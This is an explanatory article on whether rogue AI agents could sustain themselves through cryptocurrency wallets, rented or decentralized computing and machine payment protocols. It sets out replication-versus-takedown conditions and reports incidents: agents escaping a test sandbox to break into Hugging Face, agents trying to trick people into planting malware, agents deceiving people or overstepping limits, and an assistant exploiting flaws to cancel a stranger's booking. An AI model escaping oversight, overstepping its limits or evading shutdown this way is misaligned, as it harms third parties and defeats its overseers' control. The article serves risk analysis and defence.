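# Rogue AI agents and permissionless infrastructure: cryptocurrency, rented computing and decentralized inference

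## What an AI agent needs in order to keep running

A rogue AI agent is an AI agent that keeps acting and using resources with no human able or willing to direct or stop it. Most agents in use in 2026 are far from this, because the company that built the model runs it on servers it controls and can close a customer's account. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a person with no tie to an AI laboratory can run an agent on a machine that no laboratory controls. If that person abandons the agent, it keeps running as long as it has a computer and the bill is paid. Some researchers argue that the agent could pay the bill itself, using cryptocurrency and anonymous server rental. Newer networks that let strangers rent out their graphics processors, or that split a single model across many people's machines, add support to this argument. How far it holds depends partly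 on what an agent consists of and how much hardware it needs.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, nowadays usually a large language model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model can continue a text plausibly. A language model only produces text, so a second piece of software, the harness, turns that text into actions, such as running a command or filling in a web form. The harness prompts the model for a next step, carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. The computer scientist Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls this loop "Ask → Act → Report", and it can repeat thousands of times with nobody watching.

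An agent that works for more than a few minutes also needs stored memory, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. The harness saves notes and logs to a disk and feeds the relevant ones back to the model. The agent needs credentials too, meaning the passwords and digital keys that open its accounts. Without them, the model can still produce plans, but the harness cannot pay for anything or log in anywhere.

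According to the definition of self-replication in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the dangerous abilities of AI models, a complete, functional replica of an agent requires the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the system software under which the code runs) on another machine. To continue the original's business with the same money, a copy would also need the original's memory and credentials.

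All of these parts are files, so in principle they can be copied anywhere, but a developer can withhold the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access over the internet, so every request from an agent goes to a company that can refuse it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can take down the download page, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies. Someone who builds an agent on an open-weight model can avoid the cost of hardware by buying the model's output from a hosting company, but that company can then cut the agent off.

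### How much hardware a model takes

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. It takes far less computation than training, which creates the model, but an agent needs it at every turn of its loop. A stopped agent is a set of files that can run again later if a person or program starts it.

A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read through the model's weights, or a large share of them. Ordinary computer memory is slow for this. Operators therefore load the weights into the memory of a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The first thing to know about any machine is whether the weights fit:

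**memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users then round them to 8 or 4 bits. This rounding, called quantization, saves memory but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or about 13.5 gigabytes (GB). They fit on one consumer gaming graphics card, since many of these cards have 16 or 24 GB of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 54 GB and would not fit.

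A model with one trillion parameters, again at 4 bits each, needs 1,000 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes of memory, or about 500 GB. No single graphics card holds that much, but a server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB in total, which is enough. Many models of this size run faster by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but they use different parameters for different tokens, so all of them have to stay available.

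A model needs working memory in addition to the space for its weights. As it processes a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and an agent's text quickly grows long because it is full of command output and old notes. The amount of memory needed varies considerably with the model's design. For example, a model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would need 64 × 2,048 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or about a quarter of a megabyte. At that rate, 32,000 tokens would need roughly 8.4 GB. Together with the 13.5 GB of weights, this would nearly fill a 24 GB card, and twice as much text would not fit.

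The smaller model can run on a home desktop computer, which only the owner has any reason to inspect. The larger one needs a machine that few individuals own and that is normally kept in a data center, where an operator charges for its use. Larger models are generally more capable, which matters more for an agent that has to earn money to support itself or handle problems without help than for most other agents.

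### Paying, and who can refuse

People who rent servers usually pay by bank card, which can be traced to a person. Cryptocurrency payments don't go through a bank. They are recorded on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies and extend by common rules. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes a public blockchain as replicated across thousands of independent machines, which makes its history practically impossible to alter and participation permissionless. A service is permissionless when anyone who meets its technical and payment terms can use it without having their identity approved.

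A cryptocurrency wallet is a set of cryptographic keys that can authorize payments. The user of a self-custodial wallet holds the keys directly, without a bank or exchange, and a program can generate such keys as easily as a person can. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange usually leave the keys with the company, which can then block withdrawals. The prices of bitcoin and similar coins swing widely and server bills are mostly in dollars, so many payments use stablecoins, which are tokens kept near the value of a currency such as the dollar. A company usually issues these tokens and redeems them for ordinary money, and that company can also intervene.

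In an identity check, a provider verifies who a customer is, before or during service; banks call this KYC, for "know your customer". A gatekeeper is a provider that makes such a check or decides in any other way whom to admit. The broader term "chokepoint" covers any party or component that the agent depends on and that can refuse, freeze or disconnect it. A data center that requires only payment is hardly a gatekeeper, but it is a chokepoint because it can unplug a server after a complaint. The absence of identity checks is therefore much better evidence of how easily an agent might get service than of how long it could keep it.

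*Agent Inheritance Protocol* takes a stronger view, describing an agent that is paid into its own wallet, spends the income on inference, computing and storage, and needs no institution's permission to continue. Responsibility for the agent is spread across model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, and the paper says none of them can stop it. But the agent depends on its many suppliers, and whether each one is really powerless to stop it has to be settled case by case. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states more plainly the economic condition that expected revenue must cover operating costs.

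### Why the laboratory incidents are a different case

Much of what the public heard about rogue AI in 2026 concerned agents inside laboratories. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) sorts such activity into four types. Breaking in means accessing someone else's systems without authorization, and breaking out means leaving the environment built to contain the agent. Both have happened. Sourbut regards the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, as still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

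In the best-known incident, in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had set the agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated virtual computer with no open internet access, but the agents improvised a message board inside a shared software server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board.

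From July 8 the agents used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. Between July 10 and 13 they collected exposed passwords and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggests they were mainly looking for details of how the automatic scorer worked.

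OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time, because the models still ran on its computers even after the agents had reached other machines, but its staff were slow to act. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 19, after another alert, the company began to shut the runs down, though the attack had already subsided after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it had deactivated the research model behind most of the activity, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access to it.

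Testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute led to a similar episode. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source project. Again, an organization was running the test and could end it.

An agent that an outsider runs on an open-weight model does not need to escape, because it starts on a machine beyond the developer's reach. An agent or thief that copied a laboratory's secret weights to outside hardware would end up in roughly the same position, but with more difficulty. The stolen model might be stronger, and the developer would have good reason to hunt for the copy. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes this case from a rogue deployment inside the company, in which the model runs on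 the developer's own hardware without the developer's safeguards. A rogue agent inside the company needs no wallet or rented server, because the developer already pays for the computing it uses.

The laboratory incidents are relevant to outside agents only as evidence of capability. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match what its agents did soon. But OpenAI's agents had an enormous supply of inference that the company paid for. METR estimates that its investigation alone used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to models). An outside agent would have to find the money for its own inference.

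### What the word "rogue" commits one to

The Hugging Face agents were not rogue by the definition at the head of this section, since people at OpenAI could stop them and did. The press still used the word, which some writers reject altogether. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), by Glyn Moody in Techdirt, calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures the important issues. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, interviewed in *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (Collins, 2026), argues that AI companies use the label to draw attention away from their own part in an escape.

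Both complaints are strong when a company built and ran the agent but failed to monitor it. They are weaker when the person who started the agent is unknown or gone, because "rogue" is meant to identify agents that lack such a person. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich defended "rogue" in some sense of the term by comparing such agents with programs that users could not kill before they damaged files, and with old computer viruses that still circulate on the internet. Nobody thinks a virus has a mind, and Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* likewise explains that an agent can go rogue without developing a consciousness. As defined here, the word describes who has control and does not imply awareness or malice.

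### How an outside agent could start

The simplest route is deliberate release. A person sets up the agent, gives it some money and a goal, and either gives up the means of stopping it or doesn't intend to use them. The model doesn't have to malfunction. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes deliberate deployment by humans from replication on an agent's own initiative, and cites little evidence of the latter. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Deliberate release doesn't require the model to have any drive to replicate, because a human supplies the intent. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects people to do something similar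 with groups of hacking agents in the near future.

An agent could also lose its operator. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a scenario in which agents keep trading after the people they worked for die. An operator could also get bored or lose the password to the server. An abandoned agent ordinarily stops when its prepaid credit runs out, so it lasts only if it has income or a large balance. Some designs make the loss of control permanent from the start by sealing the agent's keys in protected hardware, where even the person who deployed the agent cannot reach them.

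Drift from a legitimate task is harder to assess. Axios describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waitlist, it used another flaw to cancel a stranger's place. The agent improvised the means to a goal the man had set, a pattern Axios finds across dozens of AI breaches. He could still have switched the assistant off, so the case is evidence of overstepping rather than lost control. For the user to lose control, the agent would have to put part of itself out of the user's reach. For example, an agent told to keep a website online no matter what might rent a second server as a backup without telling its user. If the user later shut down the first server, they might wrongly believe they had stopped the agent.

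An agent's starting resources depend on which of these ways it began. In a deliberate release, a human can open the accounts, complete any identity checks at sign-up and fill the wallet in advance, so the agent has to handle only later checks alone. An agent that has drifted starts with whatever its user gave it, often including accounts in the user's name, which the user or the provider can close once either notices.

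## The argument that an agent could fund and host itself

Whatever an agent starts with, whether a filled wallet or a server account in somebody's name, eventually runs out. For the agent to carry on indefinitely without a person, five things have to be true:

1. The agent can hold and spend money. If it can't, someone else has to pay its bills and can stop paying.
2. It can buy computing without a verified human identity. If it can't, it needs a person to lend a name, or it has to steal the computing.
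3. A capable enough model runs on the computing it can buy. If not, the agent has to make do with a model too weak to look after itself, or buy a better model's output from a hosting company that can cut it off.
4. The agent earns more than it costs. If it doesn't, it lasts only as long as its savings. An agent that has $6,000 and loses $20 a day stops after 300 days.
5. It replaces copies of itself faster than people shut them down. If it doesn't, the number of copies falls, sooner or later to zero.

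An agent could do harm without all five of these. One that sends fraudulent emails from a prepaid server for 300 days needs neither income nor copies of itself. Only a population of agents that lasts for years while people try to remove it needs all five.

If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The premises aren't independent, however. A better model would help an agent both earn money and set up new servers, so several premises could become true together. But better models tend to need bigger machines, which cost more and which fewer people rent out. An agent may therefore be unable to afford a model good enough to earn money.

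Some of the literature treats the premises about money and computing as one. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), people can exchange cryptocurrency for goods and services so easily that acquiring it is virtually the same as acquiring resources, which makes it a step toward self-replication. Researchers who test models for self-replication have accordingly checked whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. But an agent can rent a server with cryptocurrency only if a provider accepts it without identifying the customer, so a model that passes the wallet test has met the premise about money but not the one about computing.

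### Four levels of independence

The most developed version of the argument is in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an April 2026 paper by Wenjie Qu and Jiaheng Zhang of the National University of Singapore and Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources it needs to run, and plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation.

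Such an agent has four properties. Operational independence means that it does its tasks without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means that it can get and use enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means that it can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means that it can change its behavior, strategies or tools as its surroundings change.

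Qu and colleagues arrange the route to this state in four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, computing and payment methods that a sponsor supplies | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own funds, and expect to cover its costs | Shutting down the machine or account it depends on, whatever its balance |
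| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines and move its keys, policies and memory to them | Shutting down copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its strategies, tools and code when conditions change | No single company or authority acting alone |

From Level 3 on, any one copy is disposable, so it makes more sense to speak of a lineage than of an agent. At Level 4, the agent tracks its profits, failures and bans, proposes a change to its own methods, tests the change and puts it into use, and can reverse it if the results get worse. Its ultimate goal does not change. Qu and colleagues consider only agents whose goal the developer has fixed, such as earning revenue or surviving for a long time, so their argument doesn't depend on a model developing aims of its own.

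The order of the levels is open to question. It puts covering costs (Level 2) before self-copying (Level 3), but an agent can copy itself without earning an income. Ordinary computer worms do this by running on their victims' machines, and a person with enough money could pay for hundreds of copies of an agent that loses money. Someone who waits for profitable agents before worrying about replicating ones could therefore miss agents that replicate without making a profit.

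The copies also need a way to manage money. Each could have its own wallet and keep what it earns, which leaves the developer with neither control nor profit. They could all share a wallet that the developer set up, but then the developer could cut off their funding by emptying it. Or each could have a private wallet and pay part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the second and third designs to appear first because developers gain from them. If so, most early agents of this kind would have a human beneficiary, whom investigators could try to find by tracing the payments.

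### Breaking even and outrunning shutdowns

An agent reaches Level 2 when it satisfies this condition:

**E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry**

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a day, and C_op is its total operating cost over the same period. C_inf is the cost of inference, whether the agent buys model output or GPU time. C_tool covers external tools and paid access to other models, C_cloud covers rent for servers and storage, C_tx covers cryptocurrency transaction fees, and C_retry covers money wasted on failures and repeated attempts. If the agent runs its own model on a rented GPU, the rent could go under either C_inf or C_cloud, but should be counted only once.

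An agent that only breaks even on average will eventually go broke if its income fluctuates from day to day, like a gambler with limited savings who plays a fair game forever. Qu and colleagues have the agent keep reserves against bad periods. Larger reserves delay bankruptcy, but the agent needs an average surplus to have a real chance of avoiding it.

Level 3 has its own condition:

**λ_spawn > λ_takedown**

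Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which other people find and shut down running copies. Both are easiest to treat as rates per copy. If each copy has a 10% chance per day of starting a new one and a 5% chance per day of being shut down, the population grows by about 5% a day and doubles in two weeks. If the two rates are swapped, the population halves in two weeks.

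A lineage can also die out through bad luck while it is small. In the simplest model, where the rates stay constant and each copy's fate is independent, the chance that a lineage of n copies eventually dies out is (λ_takedown ÷ λ_spawn) to the power n. At the favorable rates above, this is one half for a single copy and about one in a thousand for ten. But if the ten copies use the same provider, draw on the same wallet or behave in the same recognizable way, their fates are not independent, because one investigation could end them all.

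The two conditions are connected, because new copies cost money. If each copy clears a surplus of s dollars a day after its running costs, and launching a new copy costs K dollars, the lineage can pay for at most s ÷ K new copies per existing copy per day. To outrun shutdowns it therefore needs

**s > K × λ_takedown**

With a launch cost of $100 and a 5% daily chance of shutdown, each copy has to make a profit of more than $5 a day to keep the population from shrinking. Defenders can raise this threshold by finding copies sooner. Making new accounts more expensive to open also raises it, even if some agents still manage to open them.

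*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler version of the growth argument. According to the post, if a GPU costs $1 an hour and an AI can continuously earn that much without help, the number of agents will grow roughly exponentially until it levels off, and the agents will then persist like an endemic virus. By the inequality above, though, an agent that earns exactly its rent can keep one copy running but cannot pay for a second.

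The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a simulation that tests whether agents replicate themselves under threat of termination. In it, an automated process periodically scales down deployed services to reclaim resources. Such a process is easier to evade than a human investigator, who can work out how the copies are connected and act against their common supplier.

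### Obstacles that remain

Qu and colleagues don't think any existing agent is fully self-sovereign, and they list four obstacles. The most basic is a shortage of evidence that agents can earn enough to support themselves. They report that the agent Manus successfully completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index benchmark, but that result dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to current agents. Their example of successful earning is an agent that, according to a LinkedIn post, published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. The $200 is revenue before costs, and it came through a publishing platform that could have closed the account.

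It is also hard to measure whether an agent makes a profit, because few benchmarks count both revenue and cost. An agent can satisfy a client and still spend more on tokens than it earns. The agent framework OpenClaw can raise costs by using many tokens, while cheaper models can lower them. The developer MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations.

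Errors can accumulate over a long task, because an agent works from its own earlier output and may build on a mistake. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right, and never recovers from an error, has about a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step task. Agents do catch some of their errors, and the problem has become less severe in software work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress is easy to verify. The agents did much worse where they needed strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. An agent trying to stay in business while providers look for it would need all three.

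The remaining obstacle is that an agent adapting its own memory, instructions or strategy can break something that used to work, and with nobody watching, the damage may go unnoticed. This weakens the case for Level 4 in particular, where the agent is supposed to survive bans and shrinking profits by changing its own methods.

### How well the replies to sceptics hold up

Qu and colleagues give two reasons why someone would build an agent they can't control. The first is that developers already suffer from suspended accounts and changes of platform policy, so an agent that depends less on any one platform could bring better long-term returns. This justifies spreading an agent over several providers, but not giving up the ability to shut it down. The second, stronger reason is that some people release software as an experiment or out of conviction, as happened with Bitcoin and the free-software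 project GNU, and it takes only one such person to release an agent.

Proponents answer the objection that agents can't earn enough by saying that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field or for part of the time, and that costs are falling. Falling costs also help the agent's competitors. A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* argues that companies selling AI services will rent increasing amounts of computing, let their agents learn to increase profits, and have them start new copies, while still being able to shut down any that malfunction. These companies would take the easy profits first. The objection is stronger in lawful markets, where a company with a bank account and a reputation has the advantage, than in fraud and other crime, where legitimate firms don't compete. Part-time operation is also difficult because a stopped agent needs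 another program or a person to restart it.

In the boldest reply, which concerns providers and governments, Qu and colleagues write that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries and pay from its own wallet. It is hard to dispute that someone, somewhere, could run such an agent, but when applied to a lineage, the claim conflicts with their own condition for persistence. If providers take agents down faster than the lineage spawns new ones, it shrinks until none are left.

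People could keep releasing new agents. Suppose they release one a day, each running copy has a 2% daily chance of starting another, and each has a 5% daily chance of being shut down. The population then settles at an average of 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), or about 33 copies. If defenders raise the daily chance of shutdown to 20%, the average falls to between five and six. The agents never quite disappear, but people supply the new ones, and police can look for those people. Spreading across providers protects a lineage from the loss of one provider, but not from the loss of a token issuer or a company's model that all the copies rely on.

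According to the paper, legal liability deters only an owner whom a court can identify, and an experimenter or criminal may not care about it. This is right about the person who releases the agent, but the agent's suppliers are often identifiable companies, and a law can put duties on them. Similarly, Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns of automated server purchases and making it possible to freeze or seize an agent's funds.

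They argue that rare agents could still be important, citing early malware, botnets and blockchains as systems that began on the fringe and had lasting effects. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under common control, only partly support this. There were few botnets compared with the number of computers on the internet, but each could control thousands of machines. The comparison gives reason to worry about a few large lineages, but not about a few small agents that each struggle to pay for one GPU.

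### What a wallet adds

Blockchain researchers have raised a similar worry. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research initiative IC3, introduces the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that cannot be shut down. Such agents may also have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and access to other tools. Someone could deploy one intending it to persist, or an agent doing ordinary work could escape its restrictions and replicate.

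The survey cites several findings about capability to argue that this is becoming possible. The length of task that leading agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration. Pan and colleagues had shown models making live copies of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues had found that models could do many of the steps needed to replicate, including starting servers at cloud providers, but could not complete the whole process and struggled particularly with identity verification. Allen and colleagues concluded that models could not yet replicate onto outside infrastructure. The experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* had already superseded this conclusion in May 2026 for agents that break into machines, but they did not solve the identity problem for agents that try to rent them.

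None of this evidence concerns an agent that people tried and failed to stop, so "unstoppable" describes a feared outcome. Definitions vary. *Self-Sovereign Agent* requires only that no single actor can easily shut the agent down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines rogue replication as a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task, and attributes its resistance to the fact that no party has authority over all the systems it runs on. If so, providers acting together might be able to end a population that none of them could end alone.

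Allen and colleagues are more sceptical of the claim, common among companies that sell wallets for agents, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of fixed rules, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A smart contract, a program that a blockchain stores and runs, can have a great deal of execution autonomy while following fixed rules. Today's AI agents usually make flexible decisions but run on a server that an administrator can switch off.

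A wallet doesn't make the agent smarter, and the administrator can still turn off the server. It lets the agent make payments without waiting for a person to approve each one, but ordinary financial companies can offer that too, through accounts that software is allowed to operate. Allen and colleagues grant that blockchain payments can be more neutral and harder to censor, in that the network processes a payment from an agent like any other.

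This disagrees with Qu and colleagues less than it may seem to, since a rich agent at their Level 2 still stops when its host shuts it down. A wallet can contribute to execution autonomy indirectly, by letting the agent pay for a second server in another country before the first one fails. Whether this works depends on what sellers will accept and whether the money stays spendable. It may be impossible for anyone else to get the keys to a self-custodial wallet, but Allen and colleagues point out that the stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions.

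### From replication tests to rogue deployments

In July 2023, well before agents had wallets of their own, METR (then known as ARC Evals) combined several of the argument's premises in a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes the model as concerning an agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges in the wild. METR did not require that the agent be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer, so the threat model also covered an open-weight agent that an outsider starts.

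METR's Beth Barnes explained the method behind such tests in a July 2024 AXRP interview, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Evaluators start with a story about how something very bad could happen, work out what the model would have to do, and turn those activities into experiments. For replication, they asked what difficulties an agent would face in finding computing to run a large model. Past versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the companies handle dangerous capabilities, also listed autonomous replication as something to track and guard against.

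*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR's work from 2024, goes further and claims that reliable replication would make server shutdowns ineffective. It also describes an evolutionary process in which copies that hide better or earn more replace the others, until humans can't regain control. This evolution is plausible if copies differ and pass on their differences, which they could do through their notes, tools and strategies even with identical weights. The claim about shutdowns is too strong, because each shutdown adds to the takedown rate, and hiding well is an advantage only if shutdowns work.

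METR later announced in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it aimed to assess the near-term risk of losing control of leading AI systems across the industry. This led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report examined whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against a high-priority effort by the company to shut them down. On motive, METR found that agents often deceived people or overstepped limits to complete hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

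The companies could redact their own non-public information and could have left the project silently. METR says it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. The emphasis on leading companies continued in the autumn. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president spoke for the organization about the Hugging Face incident and patterns of agent risk across the industry.

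These findings apply only partly to an outside agent. A company hunting for a rogue deployment on its own machines can search all of them, but nobody can do that with rented servers in several countries. An outside agent could therefore last longer with the same skills. Those skills are also changing, and METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months of its assessment, which ended in March 2026.

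## Cryptocurrency as an agent's means of payment

The first of the five premises is the easiest to satisfy, since a program can create its own wallet. Spending money usefully is harder, because the agent eventually has to pay someone who sells what it needs.

### From a random number to a payment

To make a wallet, a program picks a private key, which is a random number too large for anyone to guess. The program calculates a public key from the private key, then an address from the public key. The address is a string of characters to which other people can send money. Nobody can practically run the calculation backwards, so the agent can publish its address without giving away the private key. The whole procedure works offline. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) points out that a person needs only a key pair to get an address, and can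 create many addresses.

An agent does not have to do anything to receive cryptocurrency. The sender names the agent's address in a transfer, the network records the transfer, and the agent can look up its balance on the public ledger. But somebody has to send the first coins, and if the person who releases the agent buys them at an exchange, the exchange will usually know who that person is.

Spending takes four steps:

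1. The program writes a message with the recipient's address, the amount, a serial number that stops anyone from submitting the same transfer twice, and the highest fee it will pay.
2. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for that message. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
3. It sends the signed message to one of the network's computers, which passes it on to the others.
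4. Those computers check the signature and the balance, and one of them adds the transfer to the ledger.

The fee usually has to be paid in the network's own coin. That coin is ether on both Ethereum and Base, a cheaper network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. An agent with $500 in stablecoins but no ether can't send any of them unless someone else pays the fee.

No institution decides at any of these steps whether the agent may pay. The network's computers check only that the signature is valid and the balance is large enough. But nobody can help the agent if something goes wrong. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, warns that agents can be deceived by tricks or false data, that attackers can extract their keys, and that blockchain transfers cannot be reversed. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment. An agent that depends on its savings for years could lose all of them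 by signing one wrong message.

### Accounts that depend on a person

A bank account requires an owner. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists account opening, identity and money-laundering checks, permissions, and deciding who is liable as obstacles to software using the traditional financial system. Agents can still use ordinary money if a person or company takes responsibility. Dune, a blockchain data company, describes a Visa tool that lets agents make card payments from a command line and that more than 20 European banks were piloting.

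Companies also host cryptocurrency wallets for agents. The company keeps the private key, and the agent must ask it to sign each payment, which the company can refuse to do. The customer can also set a spending limit or a list of approved actions, and according to Wu, most current deployments have such restrictions. For a rogue agent, the most important similarity to a bank account is that the agent can't pay without the company's cooperation.

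| Means of payment | Whose identity the provider usually needs | Who can stop a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The account holder's | The bank |
| Payment card | The cardholder's | The card issuer, the card network or the seller's payment processor |
| Company-hosted agent wallet | The customer's | The hosting company, and the issuer if the money is a stablecoin |
| Self-custodial wallet | Nobody's | The issuer if the money is a stablecoin, otherwise nobody |

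A program that can create a self-custodial wallet can also put limits on it, for example with a smart contract that allows $20 of spending a day or requires a second signature. But whoever sets up the wallet chooses the limits, and someone who releases an agent and wants it to be hard to stop has no reason to include them.

### Payment protocols built for software

The most widely used payment protocol for agents is x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025. It is named after code 402, "Payment Required", in HTTP, the set of rules by which browsers and web servers communicate. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) recounts that the 1997 version of HTTP reserved the code for websites that might one day charge small sums, but that no payment system of the time could handle such payments.

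With x402, an agent requests something from a server, such as a market price. The server replies with code 402, the amount due, the seller's address and the tokens the seller accepts. The agent signs an authorization for that amount, usually in USDC, the dollar stablecoin that Circle issues. A company called a facilitator checks the authorization, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and the server delivers the market price. The agent needs no account with the seller and no ether.

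Whoever controls the payer's private key authorizes the payment. The facilitator can decline to submit the transfer, but it can't redirect the money, because the signature covers the recipient and the amount. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 facilitators on Base, one of which handled most of the activity. If a facilitator refused to serve an agent, the agent couldn't pay sellers that rely on that facilitator, but other facilitators could still process its payments.

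x402 does not require a budget or a human's approval, so any limit has to come from the wallet. A newer rival, the Machine Payments Protocol from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, lets an agent authorize a maximum amount in advance and then make many small payments against it. This cap protects an owner from overspending, but an agent with no owner could set it as high as its balance.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis from the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as a framework for verifying that a user authorized an agent's purchases. The user signs a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy and on what terms, such as a maximum price, and the seller or payment company can compare the purchase with the mandate. The payment itself goes through a card company, a bank or a stablecoin transfer, and an extension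 links AP2 to x402. A rogue agent has no user to sign for it, so a seller that accepted only mandates from people whom a bank had identified would turn it away, but sellers on x402 don't have to ask for a mandate.

### How much agents actually buy

The reported number of x402 payments is large, but their total value is small. FintecDaily, citing the analysis company Chainalysis, reports over 138 million x402 payments on Base by September 2026, of which 87% were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. The largest category was model inference, followed by data and search. FintecDaily also reports 165 million payments worth $50 million across all networks, but according to the bitcoin news site TFTC, Coinbase had already published those totals around April. Hodge's count from September is higher, at 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million on three networks.

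Counts like these are easy to inflate. Since the facilitator pays the fee, someone can pay themselves a million times at almost no cost, perhaps to make a service look popular or to collect a reward. Ling and colleagues calculate that the fees for all 136.7 million settlements in their study totaled about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each.

Investigators of fake trading normally look for identical amounts at regular intervals, but a genuine agent that buys the same data every minute produces the same pattern. Ling and colleagues instead traced which wallet had funded each buyer and where each seller's receipts went. They classed payments as fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if all the money in a group of wallets circulated within the group. They classed a payment as internal if the buyer and seller belonged to a linked group but not all the money stayed within it. Internal payments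 may be innocent, because a company that hosts many agents' wallets can leave the same trace.

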